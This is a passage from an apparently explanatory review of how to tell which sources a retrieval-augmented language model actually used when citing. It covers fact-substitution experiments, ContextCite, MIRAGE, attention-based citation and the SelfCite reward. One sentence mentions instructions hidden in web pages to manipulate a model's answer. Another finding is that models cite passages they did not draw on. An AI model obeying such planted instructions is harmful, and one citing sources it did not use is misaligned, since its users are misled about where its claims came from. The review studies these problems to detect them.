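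This supports the idea that models can rely on shallow cues when citing, but it doesn't support the idea that the answers came from memory. A model could take "Kampala" from the document and still cite it based on matching names. It would cite the right source, but for a poor reason. The experiments also used single-sentence documents, so they tested only whether the model would cite, not which of several passages it would choose.

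### Changing the facts in the documents

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where answers come from. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. If the model gives the false value, it took it from the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory.

Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. The models followed the documents at least 84% of the time, even when the documents were wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's study, the share from memory was 8.2%. That share ranged from 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years.

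Among the Qwen models, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model gave the false date but also stated the correct one and objected to the source. The smaller models almost never did this. Current frontier models are far larger, so these rates may not hold for them.

When the models answered from memory, they cited sources about as often as usual. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, although none of the passages still contained the date the model gave.

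Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment model could not distinguish between answers from memory and answers based on the passages. They argue that support checks inherently can't do this, because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but their experiment doesn't test it, because the substitution makes the cited passage contradict an answer from memory. A competent support check should have caught the mismatch. The result mainly shows that the entailment model overlooked changed dates, a weakness Li and colleagues had already found in other graders.

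### Removing text to find out what the model used

Changing facts shows whether a model relied on its documents, but not which sentence mattered. ContextCite answers that question by removing text at random. Software splits the documents into sentences and makes many copies of them, each with about half of the sentences missing. For each copy, it calculates how probable the model's original statement would be. It then fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present:

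$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $f(v)$ is the probability of the statement, and the weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 copies were enough for one set of documents with 98 sentences.

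Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite on whether it identified the sentences a model used, not on whether those sentences supported the model's statement. Removing its top-ranked sentences lowered the probability of the model generating the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods. ContextCite can also expose instructions hidden in a web page to manipulate the answer. In their tests, it ranked such an instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

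ContextCite can fail to identify a statement's source. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence may get no source, because the year remains in the first sentence even when the software removes it from the documents. Running the model on 32 copies also takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, though the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces this computation by training a formula once that uses the model's attention to predict the effects of removing text.

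*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes MIRAGE, a method that also uses the model's internal workings. MIRAGE first compares the model's predictions with and without the documents to find which words in the answer depend on them. It then finds the document that most influenced each of these words by using gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each part of the input.

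On long answers to general questions, MIRAGE's citations had a higher F1 than the citations the models wrote themselves. The score rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2. An entailment model calculated these scores, so they measure whether the cited sources support the answers, not whether Zephyr or Llama 2 used those sources.

An example from Qi and colleagues shows why this is a problem. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but one of the documents explained that entering the code stops the siren after an alarm has gone off. MIRAGE credited no document, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. Yet Zephyr may well have taken the keypad detail from that document and misstated what the code does. If so, a method that looks for the source the model used should have named the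 document.

*Reading Citations from Attention* raises the same question. Its method takes citations from a single attention head, a component that controls which earlier text the model draws on. The method achieves a citation F1 of 82.7 to 86.4, but the researchers chose the head because it pointed to sentences close in meaning to the answer, and GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the answer.

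### SelfCite's reward

The citation rewards described earlier pay for support, whereas Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built one from the effect of removing text. Let $C$ be all the text the model has, $E$ the sentences it cites and $r$ the statement it has written. One part of the reward measures how far the statement's probability drops without the cited sentences:

$$\text{drop} = \log P(r \mid C) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

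The other measures how well the probability holds up when the model has only the cited sentences:

$$\text{hold} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C).$$

When the two are added, $\log P(r \mid C)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\text{reward} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The reward is high if the model would write the statement when given only the cited sentences, but not when those sentences are removed. No human or separate judge has to assess the citation.

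Chuang and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite. For each statement, the model wrote ten candidate lists of citations, and the software kept the list with the highest reward. This raised the average citation F1 on the LongBench-Cite benchmark from 73.8 to 77.5. They then trained the model to prefer the chosen lists to its original ones, and it scored 77.9 without choosing among candidates at test time. Combining the two methods raised the score to 79.1.

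The reward favours longer lists, so the model could have learned just to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter lists in the training data. On one of the five datasets, F1 rose from 64.1 to 71.5 with this step and fell to 60.5 without it.

GPT-4o graded the citations on support, so the 5.3-point gain shows that the reward leads to citations that better support the claims, but not that the model used the cited sentences more often than before. For the same reason, SelfCite's higher F1 doesn't show that it is better than ContextCite, which scored 68.9 at best, at finding the text a model used.

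### Duplicate evidence and what the model already knows

Removing a source reveals its influence only if nothing else can take its place. The probabilities below are invented. They are for the statement that Marrow Bay closed its beach in June 2019, and the model cites the council's notice as its source.

| Situation | Only the notice | Everything except the notice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice is the only source of the date | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.64 |
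| A newspaper article gives the same date | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.07 |
| The model already knows the date | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The notice supports the claim equally well in all three cases, and the model may have read the date there each time. But when the notice is missing, the model gets the date from the newspaper in the second case and from its weights in the third.

Duplicates are the easier problem. If the model cites both the notice and the newspaper, removing both makes the date improbable again, so the reward is high. ContextCite splits the credit between them. Suppose the left-hand side of its formula falls by $L$ when both sources are missing and stays the same if either is present. In copies without the notice, the newspaper is present half the time, so the average fall is $L/2$, and each source gets a weight of about $L/2$. These weights wrongly predict that removing the notice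 alone would matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when many sources repeat the same information. Still, this seems a reasonable way to share credit between two equally good sources.

The model's own knowledge is harder to test as a source, because nobody can remove it from the weights for a single question. If the model still gives "Berlin" a high probability as the capital of Germany after all the documents are removed, it didn't need them to answer, but it may still have copied the answer from one when they were there.

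Abbas and colleagues found that this limits removal in practice. They scored each method by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, on how well it distinguished answers based on memory from those based on the documents. Removing one passage at a time scored only 0.54 to 0.67. The best approach compared the model's predictions at the disputed date with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. They note that even this approach measures what information the model had, not what it used.

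A score of 0.79 is too low to act on when answers from memory are rare, because most flags would probably be false, as with CiteAudit's warnings about fake references. Abbas and colleagues tried acting on their best signal and found that it did not make the citations more accurate about where claims came from.

With a reliable detector, a system could serve both kinds of reader by saying when a claim came from memory and linking to a page that supports it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Omitting it would help someone tracing the answer but leave other readers without a page to check. *ProvenAI* (2026) already scores the two questions separately, measuring whether the citations match the expected sources and whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations.
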